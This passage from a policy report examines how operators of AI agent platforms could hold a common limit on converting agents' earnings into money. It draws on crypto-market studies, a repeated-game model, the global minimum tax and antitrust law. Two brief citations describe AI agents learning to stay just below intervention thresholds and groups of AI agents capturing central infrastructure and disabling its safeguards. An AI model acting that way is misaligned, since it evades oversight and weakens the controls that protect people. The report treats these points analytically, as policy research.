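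Regional data can't prove that the SEC caused the shift, because they don't track individual issuers. A project that abandoned plans for a US sale and registered in Switzerland looks the same in these data as a Swiss project that never considered the US. Europe is also the only region the test treats as affected, so the estimate includes the effects of anything else that happened there after mid-2017. Switzerland published guidance on token sales in February 2018, and Malta, Gibraltar and Liechtenstein brought in laws to attract blockchain companies. When Sharma and colleagues left out Switzerland, Britain, Estonia, Malta, Cyprus and Gibraltar, the estimate fell from 13.88 to 5.66.

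The same test applied to North America gives a small increase of about 1.3 offerings a month, which does not support the idea that American issuers left in large numbers. A mass departure should have produced a decrease, although North America may have benefited from the boom more than regions with hardly any offerings.

Sharma and colleagues mostly located projects by where their legal entities were registered, so some projects counted as European may have kept their staff outside Europe. They say the evidence does not justify strong causal claims. The data are consistent with a strict announcement in one place sending new projects elsewhere, but they would look much the same if Europe had become more attractive for unrelated reasons.

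### Traders after exchanges removed USDT

MiCA also requires stablecoin issuers to obtain authorisation. Circle obtained it for USDC, but Tether did not seek it for USDT, the larger of the two coins. Several exchanges therefore stopped offering USDT trading to users in the European Economic Area (the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein). Those users could trade something else on the same exchange or look for another that still offered USDT.

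Borri and Shakhnov compared daily trading on the 14 exchanges in the 15 days before and after 1 April 2025, the day after a wave of removals. They classed an exchange as EU-facing if the EU supplied more than 10% of its web audience. Only Bitstamp, Coinbase, Gemini and Kraken met this test. The other ten included Binance and OKX.

After adjusting for each exchange's earlier trend, the study found that USDT trading fell by about 20% on the EU-facing exchanges relative to the others. USDC trading rose by about 4% on the same basis, too little to distinguish from chance. As a result, USDC's share of trading in the two coins rose by about six percentage points on the EU-facing exchanges relative to the rest. Beforehand, that share had averaged roughly 46% on the EU-facing exchanges and 7% on the others.

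The change is barely visible across all 14 exchanges combined, where USDC's share rose from 17.70% to 18.24%. Daily trading in USDC grew from $1.18 billion to $1.91 billion, and in USDT from $5.46 billion to $8.56 billion.

The EU-facing exchanges handled only about 9% of the sample's trading across all tokens, too little to move the total much. If a coin's share rises by six points on venues with 9% of the trade and stays the same elsewhere, its overall share rises by about half a point. That is close to the actual change, but partly by luck, because the 9% covers more than these two coins and the six-point figure gives every exchange equal weight.

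Displaced trade can also reappear on another venue. Suppose, hypothetically, that strict exchanges handle 100 units of USDT trading and other exchanges handle 900, and a rule drives 20 units off the strict ones. If all 20 move to the other exchanges, the total stays at 1,000 and those exchanges grow by 2.2%. If the traders stop trading instead, the total falls by 2%. In a month when trading rises by more than half, as it did in April 2025, nobody could tell from the total which of these had happened.

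The study measures trading volumes and does not track individual traders, so it does not prove that they changed exchange. The small change in USDC trading suggests that few traders replaced USDT with USDC on the same exchange, but traders may have started trading against euros or dollars, or traded less.

Whether the rule succeeded depends on its aim. The 20% fall matters most if the aim was to keep unauthorised coins off the exchanges that Europeans use. But the rule had little visible effect on worldwide use of USDT, so it did much less to serve any broader aim of reducing that use. Similarly, an operator that limits conversion might protect its own customers from fraud while barely changing how much agent money reaches the wider economy.

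The result depends on the choice of date. Of the four EU-facing exchanges, only Kraken removed USDT for European users on 31 March 2025. Coinbase had removed it in December 2024, Bitstamp in January 2025 and Gemini in February. When Borri and Shakhnov used each exchange's own removal date, the shift in USDC's share shrank by almost half and was no longer statistically significant.

All four exchanges also had many American visitors. President Trump announced sweeping tariffs on 2 April 2025, and if American traders reacted differently from others, their reaction could look like an effect of MiCA. On the other hand, the comparison could understate MiCA's effect, because Binance, one of the ten comparison exchanges, stopped offering USDT to Europeans on 31 March.

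With so few exchanges, the result could be due to chance, so Borri and Shakhnov repeated the calculation for all 1,001 ways of picking four exchanges out of 14. Only about six in a thousand produced a shift in USDC's share as large as the real one. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but this check can't rule out another cause that affected the same four exchanges. The study is reasonable evidence that the rule changed what people traded on the exchanges that applied it, and weaker evidence about where the lost trade went.

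### Fake trading and whether customers punished it

Customers might leave a loosely regulated venue if it served them badly, and wash trading offers a way to test this. Wash trading means trading with oneself to make a market look busier than it is, and US law has banned it on stock and commodity markets since the 1930s. Crypto exchanges had a motive for it in 2019 because CoinMarketCap, a website many customers used to choose an exchange, ranked exchanges almost entirely by reported trading volume.

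Cong, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Crypto Wash Trading*, studied 29 exchanges between July and November 2019. They counted an exchange as regulated if it held New York's licence for crypto businesses. They then looked for three patterns that normal trading tends to produce:

- The first digits of trade sizes follow Benford's law, under which about 30% of numbers begin with 1 and fewer than 5% begin with 9.
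- Trades cluster at round amounts, because people tend to think in round numbers.
- Very large trades become rarer at a steady mathematical rate.

The regulated exchanges passed every test, while more than half of the unregulated ones failed at least half of theirs. Automated programs often trade in unrounded amounts, so Cong and colleagues used trade sizes to estimate fake trading. They measured the normal ratio of unrounded to round trades on regulated exchanges and treated any excess elsewhere as fake. By this method, 77.5% of the volume reported by unregulated exchanges was fake.

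That estimate assumes that honest trading programs behave alike on both kinds of exchange. After adjusting for differences such as age and web traffic, Cong and colleagues put the average across unregulated exchanges at about 61%. A method based on Benford's law gave 16.3%, but it misses fake trades spread evenly across first digits, so they treat that figure as a lower bound.

The regulated exchanges had attracted little trading, with only 0.8% of the market's reported volume. Even if 77.5% of the other exchanges' volume was fake, the regulated exchanges' share of genuine trading would have been about 3.5%. Getting a licence does not seem to have driven customers away, though. Coinbase's volume grew after it obtained its New York licence in 2017, but that was a boom year for crypto generally.

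The regulated exchanges may have behaved well because New York could punish them, or because honest exchanges were the ones that applied for licences. Cong and colleagues do not claim to separate these explanations. Exchanges that had to leave China after its 2017 ban provide some further evidence. Amiram, Lyandres and Rabetti (2021), in *Competition and Product Quality*, found that those that moved to places with stricter standards substantially reduced their fake trading. They compared each exchange with its own past, so the result can't come simply from honest exchanges having always been different. However, an exchange that chose a stricter place may already have decided to cut its fake trading.

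They mainly studied competition. Using data on 37 exchanges over six and a half years, they found more fake trading in a currency pair when many exchanges offered that pair. Fake trading also tended to increase when a new competitor arrived. Competition was therefore associated with worse conduct, as critics of regulatory competition would expect.

Customers punished the exchanges for fake trading, but slowly. Amiram and colleagues found that an increase of one standard deviation (a measure of how much a quantity typically varies) in fake trading was associated with a rise of 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations in an exchange's estimated commission income over three months, but a fall of 0.2 to 0.3 over twelve months. Visits to the exchange's website also showed a large early gain and a larger later loss. According to Lyandres's summary, the final version of the paper, *Trading volume manipulation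 and competition among centralized crypto exchanges* (2025), also found early gains and later punishment.

The operators' game used one number to represent how strongly customers prefer an open venue. These results suggest that the number can change sign over time, with customers rewarding a loose venue for some months before they turn against it. An established operator would have to consider the later loss, but a small agent site that may not last a year could take the early gain and close before the loss came.

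Traders could also find out when an exchange's volume was mostly fake, because they got a poor price when they tried to sell a large amount there. Over time, they learned to avoid such exchanges. When open conversion harms someone who never uses the platform, the deployer has no similar experience to learn from, so deployers are unlikely to leave the platform, even later.

These figures cover the early years of crypto trading and are not estimates for today. After the scale of the problem became known, CoinMarketCap began using measures that are harder to fake, such as web traffic. Directories of agent platforms could face the same problem as its earlier ranking, because ranking platforms by registered agents or completed jobs would reward operators for inventing agents and jobs.

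### How closely deployers resemble traders

A trader's USDT is worth about the same on any exchange that accepts it, and the trader doesn't need to know who is buying. But an agent may lose its ratings, permissions and regular customers when it moves to another platform. For a given benefit, a conversion limit should therefore drive away fewer deployers than a comparable rule would drive away traders.

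But a deployer may gain much more by moving. A European who lost access to USDT could use USDC on the same exchange and give up very little. The deployer in the earlier example stood to gain about $45,000 a year by escaping a one-fifth limit, and the strict platform offered nothing close to a replacement for that money. If removing one of two nearly identical coins could reduce trading in it by a fifth, a limit on four-fifths of a deployer's income might provoke a much stronger response, even with higher switching costs.

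The source of the rule also matters. The exchanges removed USDT because of a law that protected users in the European Economic Area, and the same law applied to any other exchange that wanted to serve those users legally. When an operator adopts a conversion limit on its own, its rivals don't have to follow it, so its deployers can move to any of them, including one in the same city.

A deployer whose agent sells a standard service to strangers for USDC is in nearly the same position as a crypto trader, especially if the agent's ratings are worth little. A strict operator would probably lose these deployers first. It could keep deployers with a few regular customers for some time, even while a looser rival grew quickly.

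## How operators could hold a common limit on conversion

A deployer can escape a conversion limit only if another operator has a looser one. If every operator applied the same limit, none would lose customers to another because of it. In the two-operator game, though, each operator did better by breaking a shared limit than by keeping it. That game had a single round, whereas real operators compete year after year, so one that breaks an agreement may lose more later than it gains immediately.

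### When keeping the agreement pays

If both operators keep openness at 0.2, each earns $510,000 a year. An operator that opens fully while its rival keeps to the limit earns $606,000. Once both open fully, each earns $350,000.

Suppose each operator keeps to the limit until the other breaks it, then opens fully for good. Let δ be the weight an operator gives to next year's profit compared with this year's. In millions of dollars, keeping the agreement is worth 0.51/(1 − δ), and breaking it is worth 0.606 + 0.35δ/(1 − δ). Keeping it is at least as good if

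δ ≥ (0.606 − 0.51)/(0.606 − 0.35) = 0.375

An established company would pass this test easily. If it discounts future profit at 10% a year, its weight is 1/1.1, or 0.91. But an operator that may not exist next year must also multiply this weight by its chance of survival. A small agent site with a 40% chance of lasting the year has a weight of 0.36, so it would break the agreement.

Slow detection makes cheating more attractive. If the rival takes three years to notice, an operator that cheats earns $606,000 a year for three years before it loses anything. The condition becomes δ³ ≥ 0.375, so the weight δ must be at least 0.72. Any operator with more than about a one-in-five chance of closing each year would cheat.

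The threat to open permanently is also less believable than the formula assumes. After a breach, both operators would earn more by returning to the limit than by carrying out the threat, and an operator that expects the other to return has less reason to keep to the limit.

The agreement gets harder to hold as the number of operators grows. In the two-operator game, an operator that opens fully takes 32% of its strict rival's customers. The table assumes that such an operator takes 32% of every strict rival's customers, that all operators start with equal shares of the same market, and that each venue's gains and harms shrink in proportion to its share.

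| Number of operators | Weight needed if rivals notice after one year | Weight needed if they notice after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 0.62 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.96 |

If one of ten operators cheats on the agreement, it can win customers from nine rivals at once, but if it complies, it receives only a tenth of the profit that the agreement protects. If detection is also slow, even the established company with a weight of 0.91 would cheat.

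A new operator that hasn't joined the agreement can undermine it. If three operators all keep to an openness of 0.2, each earns $340,000. If the third stays outside the agreement and opens fully, it earns $511,000 and the two members earn $201,000 each. That is less than the $233,000 each would earn if all three were fully open, so the members would be better off with no agreement than with a limit of 0.2. If the outsider is fully open, the members do best by raising their common limit to 0.75, which earns them $242,000 each. The agreement can survive at that limit, but the limit is far above the social optimum of 0.3.

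Operators can also cheat while appearing to comply. Suppose a deployer earns 100,000 credits, worth $1 each, and converts the permitted 20,000, and the operator then pays it a $40,000 "marketing grant". The deployer has taken out 60% of its earnings, although the published limit is 20%. The largest deployers would probably get such offers first, since a few private deals are easier to hide than a change in the terms of service.

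An honest operator that loses business can't tell whether a rival is paying secret grants or has improved its service. If it lifts its own limit on conversion whenever business falls, the agreement will collapse even if nobody cheats. But if it waits for proof, it gives cheats the extra years that make cheating profitable.

### A shared ceiling and audited figures

The simplest limit is a ceiling, such as a rule that no member lets deployers convert more than a fifth of their earnings. Members would first have to agree on what counts as conversion. If the rule covered only dollars, an operator could avoid it by paying in stablecoins or gift cards. Most of the paying platforms described earlier already pay in stablecoins and would have to rebuild their payment systems before they could enforce any ceiling.

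Operators would also have to agree on how high to set the limit. In the earlier game, a cartel of operators that bear little of the harm would choose an openness of 0.5, and a cartel of operators that bear more would choose 0.13. An established company with a reputation to protect would therefore want a much lower limit than a new site with little to lose.

Audited conversion figures would make a ceiling easier to hold because they would expose cheats sooner. Each member would report how much its deployers earned and how much they took out, including grants and any goods the operator bought from them. An outside auditor would compare the report with bank and blockchain records. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev et al.) proposes a suitable record for agents' transactions, a ledger that allows only additions and cryptographically links each entry to the one before, so nobody can alter an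 old entry unnoticed.

A reliable ledger can still contain misleading trades. If deployers earn a million credits and convert 400,000, the converted share is 40%. An operator that adds a million credits of sham trade between its own agents can report 20%. Crypto exchanges faked trades just to rise in a ranking, so an auditor should expect operators to try this.

Tomašev and colleagues describe a related problem, that agents may learn to stay just below any threshold that triggers an intervention. They recommend that monitors keep some of their measures secret and change them over time. Auditors could do the same with operators, though members might not accept penalties under a test they had never seen.

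### A common register and refusal to deal

Tomašev and colleagues also propose a central directory in which each agent has a permanent cryptographic identity. An agent could enter the market only after its owner had proved their legal identity, and the same rule would apply to any agents it created.

Operators don't need such a register to stop deployers from evading a flat limit of one-fifth by splitting their earnings among several accounts, because a fifth of the total is the same however they divide it. But if operators let everyone convert the first $500 a month freely, a firm with 40 agents under 40 names could convert $20,000 a month before the limit applied. A register would expose the firm unless it had signed up its agents through friends or shell companies. The register could also show members which of their deployers ran copies on outside venues, if those venues used the same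 identities.

Whoever runs the register can shut an agent out of every member's market. Tomašev and colleagues warn that powerful people, or a group of AI agents, could capture such central infrastructure and disable its safeguards or turn them into weapons. Operators that ran the register jointly would also have a commercial reason to misuse it, since they could delay registering agents that competed with their own.

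Members could go further and refuse to recognise work records from venues outside the agreement. If developers respond as they do in *Developer Investment in Agentic Platforms*, refusal would make outside venues worse places to build a good agent, but members would also lose some capable newcomers.

Refusal would do little to hold deployers that don't depend on ratings. A deployer that keeps a copy of its agent on a member platform also keeps its record there.

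Members can easily refuse balances from a loose venue when those balances are credits. But USDC from a loose venue looks like any other USDC, so a member that accepts USDC would have to trace where each payment came from.

### Top-up charges and the global minimum tax

A charge could take back part of what a deployer gains from a looser venue without shutting the deployer out. Governments have used this idea since 2024 in the global minimum tax, known as Pillar Two. It applies to multinational groups with yearly revenue of at least €750 million and aims to make them pay at least 15% on their profits in every country.

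Suppose a group earns €100 million in a country that taxes it at 5%. It pays €5 million there and owes a top-up of €10 million to reach the 15% minimum, if we ignore an allowance for staff and physical assets. Mayer Brown's *OECD Pillar Two Side by Side System and New Safe Harbors* (2026) sets out who can collect the top-up. The low-tax country can collect it through a domestic top-up tax. If it does not, the country of the group's parent company can. As a backstop, other countries where the group operates can collect what remains.

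The group pays €15 million in each case, so the low rate saves it nothing. If a low-tax country doesn't collect the €10 million, another country will. The scheme therefore gives the company less reason to move and the country less reason to undercut others' tax rates.

Low-tax places have responded largely as this reasoning predicts. Guernsey, Jersey and Bermuda expect large windfalls. Guernsey's treasury lead told the Financial Times that fewer than 10% of multinationals were relocating because of the higher tax, according to an excerpt quoted by Speck (2026), in *Do Tax Havens Win Under Pillar 2?*

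The OECD (2026), the intergovernmental body that coordinates the tax, found that effective tax rates rose in the tax's first year among the companies it covered, with no statistically significant fall in their investment or employment. Thomas reported for Reuters in July 2026 that the study compared companies just above the revenue threshold with those just below it. Thomas also reported that the tax raised €79 billion to €109 billion in its first year and that more than 60 countries and territories apply the rules.

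Michel (2026), of the libertarian Cato Institute, is less impressed, noting in *Global Minimum Tax Shortfall Undercuts OECD's Own Selling Points* that about 55 jurisdictions participate and that revenue was roughly a third of what the OECD had projected in 2023. One year is also too short to rule out a fall in investment, which Michel expects to reach about 8%.

Michel also argues that governments could have achieved much the same result separately, without the OECD's elaborate system, because the largest increases in tax rates occurred among groups whose home countries applied the parent-company rule. This objection matters more for conversion limits because, if it is correct, a few governments with authority over most large deployers could charge them for using loose venues without waiting for every other country to agree.

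### The exemption for American groups

In January 2026 the participating governments exempted groups with American parent companies from the parent-company rule and the backstop for financial years starting on or after 1 January 2026. The agreement involved 147 countries and jurisdictions, according to the OECD's *International community agrees way forward on global minimum tax package*. The stated reason was that the United States already has comparable minimum taxes. Other countries can apply for the same status, but only the United States had it when Mayer Brown wrote.

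Domestic top-up taxes still apply to American groups. A country that spared them would lose official recognition for its top-up tax, so it can't easily use the exemption to attract them.

The change still weakens the scheme. Wolters Kluwer's *The Side-by-Side Package and the fate of the Global Minimum Tax* argues that the backstop has lost much of its purpose, and that governments now rely on widespread adoption of domestic top-up taxes but have less reason to adopt them. If a low-tax country doesn't tax an American group, other participating countries can no longer collect the difference, although the United States may. Britain expects to lose about £600 million a year, according to Morning Star's *Britain losing £600m a year from US exemption to landmark international corporation tax deal* (2026).

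The scheme has survived, though. The OECD estimates that, even with the exemption, it would raise an extra $91 billion to $155 billion a year and reduce profit shifting by 22.6% to 44.6%, according to EY's *Report on recent US international tax developments* (2026). The participating governments have promised a review by 2029.

The United States had unusual leverage. Congress had considered retaliatory taxes on foreign companies, and Mayer Brown expected that adopting the exemption promptly would make that proposal less likely to return. A dominant agent platform could likewise threaten to stop dealing with the other members unless they exempted it.

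Competition can also shift to whatever the rules don't restrict. The January agreement exempts certain tax incentives for spending or production from the top-up, up to a cap based mainly on payroll and physical assets. Speck asks whether countries will now compete through such incentives. Operators bound by a conversion ceiling could similarly compete by offering grants and free computing time.

### What a top-up would look like for agents

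In the earlier example, a deployer with $100,000 of yearly earnings was $45,036 better off on the open venue than on the strict one. After expected losses, it had $90,000 to convert. Suppose a gateway lets the first fifth through, as the strict venue would, and takes a percentage of the remaining $72,000. A charge of about 63% would cancel the gain. If the deployer plans only one year ahead and faces a switching cost of $10,000, a charge of about 49% would keep it from moving.

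Charges that high would encourage deployers to hide where their money came from. A closer copy of the minimum tax would replace the ceiling with a minimum charge on all conversion. If the minimum were 15% and a venue charged only 5%, the gateway would collect the other 10%. The venue would then have a reason to raise its own charge and keep the money. A minimum charge would not cap the flow of money out of sandboxes, but the revenue could compensate people harmed by conversion.

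The main difficulty is knowing where an agent earned its money. The minimum tax applies to large groups that already prepare consolidated accounts, but the only evidence available to a gateway may be a transfer of USDC from the deployer's wallet, and some agents earn only a few dollars. A top-up charge is therefore more realistic for large firms, which could file yearly accounts of what their agents earned on each venue.

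### Gateways as enforcers

Gateways could also enforce a limit by refusing to pay out money from venues outside the agreement. They have some advantages over platforms. A bank or licensed exchange already checks its customers' identities and could lose its licence. An operator abroad that wants its deployers to receive dollars also needs at least one gateway to cooperate.

American online gambling shows the strength and the weakness of this approach. A 2006 law required banks and card networks to block payments for unlawful internet gambling. PartyGaming, a large poker company listed in London, left the American market at once, but PokerStars and Full Tilt Poker stayed and took much of the business.

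In April 2011 federal prosecutors charged the founders of both companies, alleging that the companies had disguised gamblers' payments as purchases from invented online shops and had persuaded a few struggling banks to process payments in return for investments. The payment block alone had not stopped the companies from offering real-money games to Americans, but the criminal charges did. By then, the operator that obeyed the rule had spent more than four years losing business to those that evaded it.

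Agents' earnings would be harder to block. A deployer can pay suppliers directly in USDC without using a bank. Deployers who need dollars can look for the least careful gateway, so gateways would need a common rule as much as operators do. Some gateways, including OKX and Coinbase, have a financial interest in conversion because they earn fees when people sell tokens.

The law can overcome that reluctance, as it did when EU rules led exchanges to stop offering USDT to Europeans. Gateways that act without a legal duty may also refuse too many deployers. If investigating a small deployer costs a gateway more than the deployer pays in fees, the gateway may turn away honest and dishonest deployers alike.

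### When a common limit is a cartel

A deployer might call all these agreements a conspiracy among competitors to trap its money. In the first example, the translation firm had 500 credits a month that it could neither convert nor use. If buyers had paid $500 for those credits and nobody redeemed them, the operator would keep the money. Two operators that agreed on a one-fifth limit would be protecting that income from competition.

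The earlier game leaves this income out. It assumes that each operator gains 0.1 per unit of its own openness, whether or not it wins customers. If locked balances were worth the same amount to the operator, the two would cancel out, and a cartel would allow no conversion. To show that its limit is not a way to keep customers' money, an operator could place locked balances with an independent trustee and give up any claim to them.

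Even without income from locked balances, the cartel in the game can be too strict. If operators bear all the harm from their own venues, the yearly net gain is $50,000 under a cartel, compared with $90,000 under competition. Making operators liable for harm therefore weakens the case for letting them agree on a limit.

#### United States law

The main American statute is the Sherman Act of 1890, which bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as price-fixing, as illegal without examining their effects. They judge others by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

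An agreement on payment terms can fall into the stricter category. In *Catalano v. Target Sales* (1980), beer wholesalers had agreed to stop giving retailers short-term credit. The Supreme Court treated this as price-fixing because interest-free credit is in effect a discount. A deployer could argue that credits it can't withdraw are worth less than dollars, so operators that agree on a conversion limit are agreeing to pay it less.

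Operators would probably reply that the limit protects the public. Engineers made a similar argument in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), defending their ban on competitive bidding by saying that such bidding would lead to cheap and dangerous work. The Supreme Court refused to accept that competition itself was the danger. An agreement among operators that served only to reduce harm to outsiders would face the same difficulty.

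Public supervision can affect whether antitrust law allows a joint rule. In 1963 the Supreme Court ruled against the New York Stock Exchange for ordering its members to cut their private wires to a Texas securities dealer without giving him a hearing. The SEC had no power to review the exchange's order. In 1975 the Court let the same exchange's fixed commissions stand because the SEC had the power to supervise them and had used it. Operators that refused to deal with an outside venue would have a much stronger legal defense if a regulator had approved the rule and could hear the venue's complaint.

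Setting standards carries less antitrust risk than agreeing on a shared conversion limit. A 2004 law requires courts to apply the rule of reason to the work of standards organisations, and limits the damages if an organisation has notified the government. The law protects the organisation but not the companies that take part, and it doesn't cover price-fixing. Competitors may also lobby together for a law, so operators could ask Congress for a conversion limit that they couldn't safely agree on among themselves.

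Uncertainty about the law can discourage harmless cooperation too. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, makes this argument about the companies developing the most advanced AI models. In 2024 Anthropic asked regulators for guidance on what safety coordination the law allowed. Until that year, the two federal antitrust agencies had joint guidelines acknowledging that competitors sometimes need to collaborate.

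Felstead's proposals include new legislation and official guidance to protect useful collaboration. Felstead considers types of cooperation ranging from sharing safety incident reports to agreeing to pause development when a model crosses a danger threshold. A register of agents is more like information sharing, while a conversion ceiling is closer to a pause because it restricts what each company offers its customers. Felstead lists restrictions on output among the possible antitrust concerns.

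#### European Union law

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements that restrict competition, including those that fix prices "or any other trading conditions". A common conversion limit would be an obvious candidate for this ban. An agreement can still be lawful if it brings real improvements, gives consumers a fair share of them, restricts competition no more than necessary and leaves substantial competition in place.

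Washing machine manufacturers set a precedent for a safety or environmental agreement. In 2000 the European Commission approved their deal to stop making and importing the least efficient models. Machines became more expensive, but buyers recovered the difference through lower electricity bills, and everyone benefited from less pollution.

Deployers would bear the cost of a conversion limit, while many of the benefits would go to people who never use the platforms. Under the Commission's 2023 guidelines, benefits to society count only if the people who receive them overlap substantially with the customers who bear the cost. Operators might meet this condition if the limit mainly protected buyers on their own platforms from fraud, but meeting it would be much harder if the aim was to protect translators' jobs.

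They would also have to show that no milder measure would work. A 30-day delay on withdrawals or a deposit from each deployer might protect buyers from fraud just as well as a permanent limit would. A temporary halt on conversion might be enough to deal with a sudden crash.

EU courts allow some self-regulation. In 2002 the Court of Justice upheld a Dutch bar rule against partnerships between lawyers and accountants because the rule served the proper practice of law. In December 2023 the court held that this reasoning can't justify an agreement whose purpose is to restrict competition. Technical standards are easier to defend if anyone can take part in setting them, the process is transparent, and companies remain free not to comply.

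Operators on both sides of the Atlantic could probably develop a common way to measure conversion and let each company choose its own limit. A binding limit would need the backing of a government or regulator, much as the SEC backed the American stock exchanges' common voting policy. A top-up charge would also need that backing, because private companies that jointly set one would be fixing a price.

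### What standards bodies and researchers have proposed

Existing standards for agents deal mostly with getting messages and payments through correctly. One of them, AP2, uses verifiable credentials to tie each payment to its authorisation, according to *Developer Investment in Agentic Platforms*. This helps a merchant confirm that an agent may spend its owner's money, but neither AP2 nor x402, the payment standard described earlier, restricts what the owner does with the agent's earnings.

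The companies behind x402 could coordinate more than they do. *Governance by Design* lists Coinbase, Cloudflare, Google, Visa, Circle, Amazon's cloud division and Stripe as backers of x402, and several of them are gateways themselves. In the paper, Ruan compared the OpenClaw agent sites with a checklist of 64 institutional functions drawn from the sociologist Talcott Parsons. Ruan found at most 19% of the functions in place and no coordination among them, and saw the same pattern in x402 and other agent infrastructure. The percentage depends heavily on Ruan's own checklist, but the lack of coordination fits the differing terms on the agent sites.

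*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, distinguishes shared environments, where several organisations accept common rules, from open ones, which have no central authority. An agreement among operators would create common rules for its members, but venues that did not join would remain in the open environment. The report aims to identify gaps that neither single organisations nor voluntary coalitions can close, but does not recommend policies.

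To prevent safe havens, Tomašev and colleagues propose in *Distributional AGI Safety* that every agent market meet a basic set of safety standards. They also suggest that international agreements may need ways to verify compliance. Because these standards concern the safety of agents and markets, an operator could meet all of them and still let deployers convert everything they earned.

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026), which concerns the developers of advanced models, accepts that some countries will stay outside any agreement and become regulatory havens. It argues that common minimum rules in the United States, the EU and one other major jurisdiction would still do a lot to discourage companies from shopping for lax rules. For agent platforms, the effect would depend on where deployers and buyers live, since a foreign operator that loses access to the largest markets gains little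 from permissive rules at home. The American exemption from the minimum tax suggests that getting the United States to accept the same rules as everyone else may be the hardest part.

Companies can sometimes shop among venues even under a common law. The EU's AI Act provides for national regulatory sandboxes, the supervised trial schemes described earlier. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) expects companies to exploit differences among them and calls on governments to coordinate through the EU's AI Board. Crypto exchanges have already been able to choose among national regulators in a similar way under the EU's crypto law.

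A different proposal in *Distributional AGI Safety* could be adapted to conversion more directly. Tomašev and colleagues suggest tiny taxes on dealings between agents, to discourage floods of automated offers and reduce the risk of a flash crash. They model these on the tax on currency exchange that the economist James Tobin proposed in the 1970s to calm currency markets. Tobin wanted the tax to be the same in every country. A tax on exchanging agents' credits for ordinary money would be closer to Tobin's idea than the taxes they suggest, but they do not propose one.
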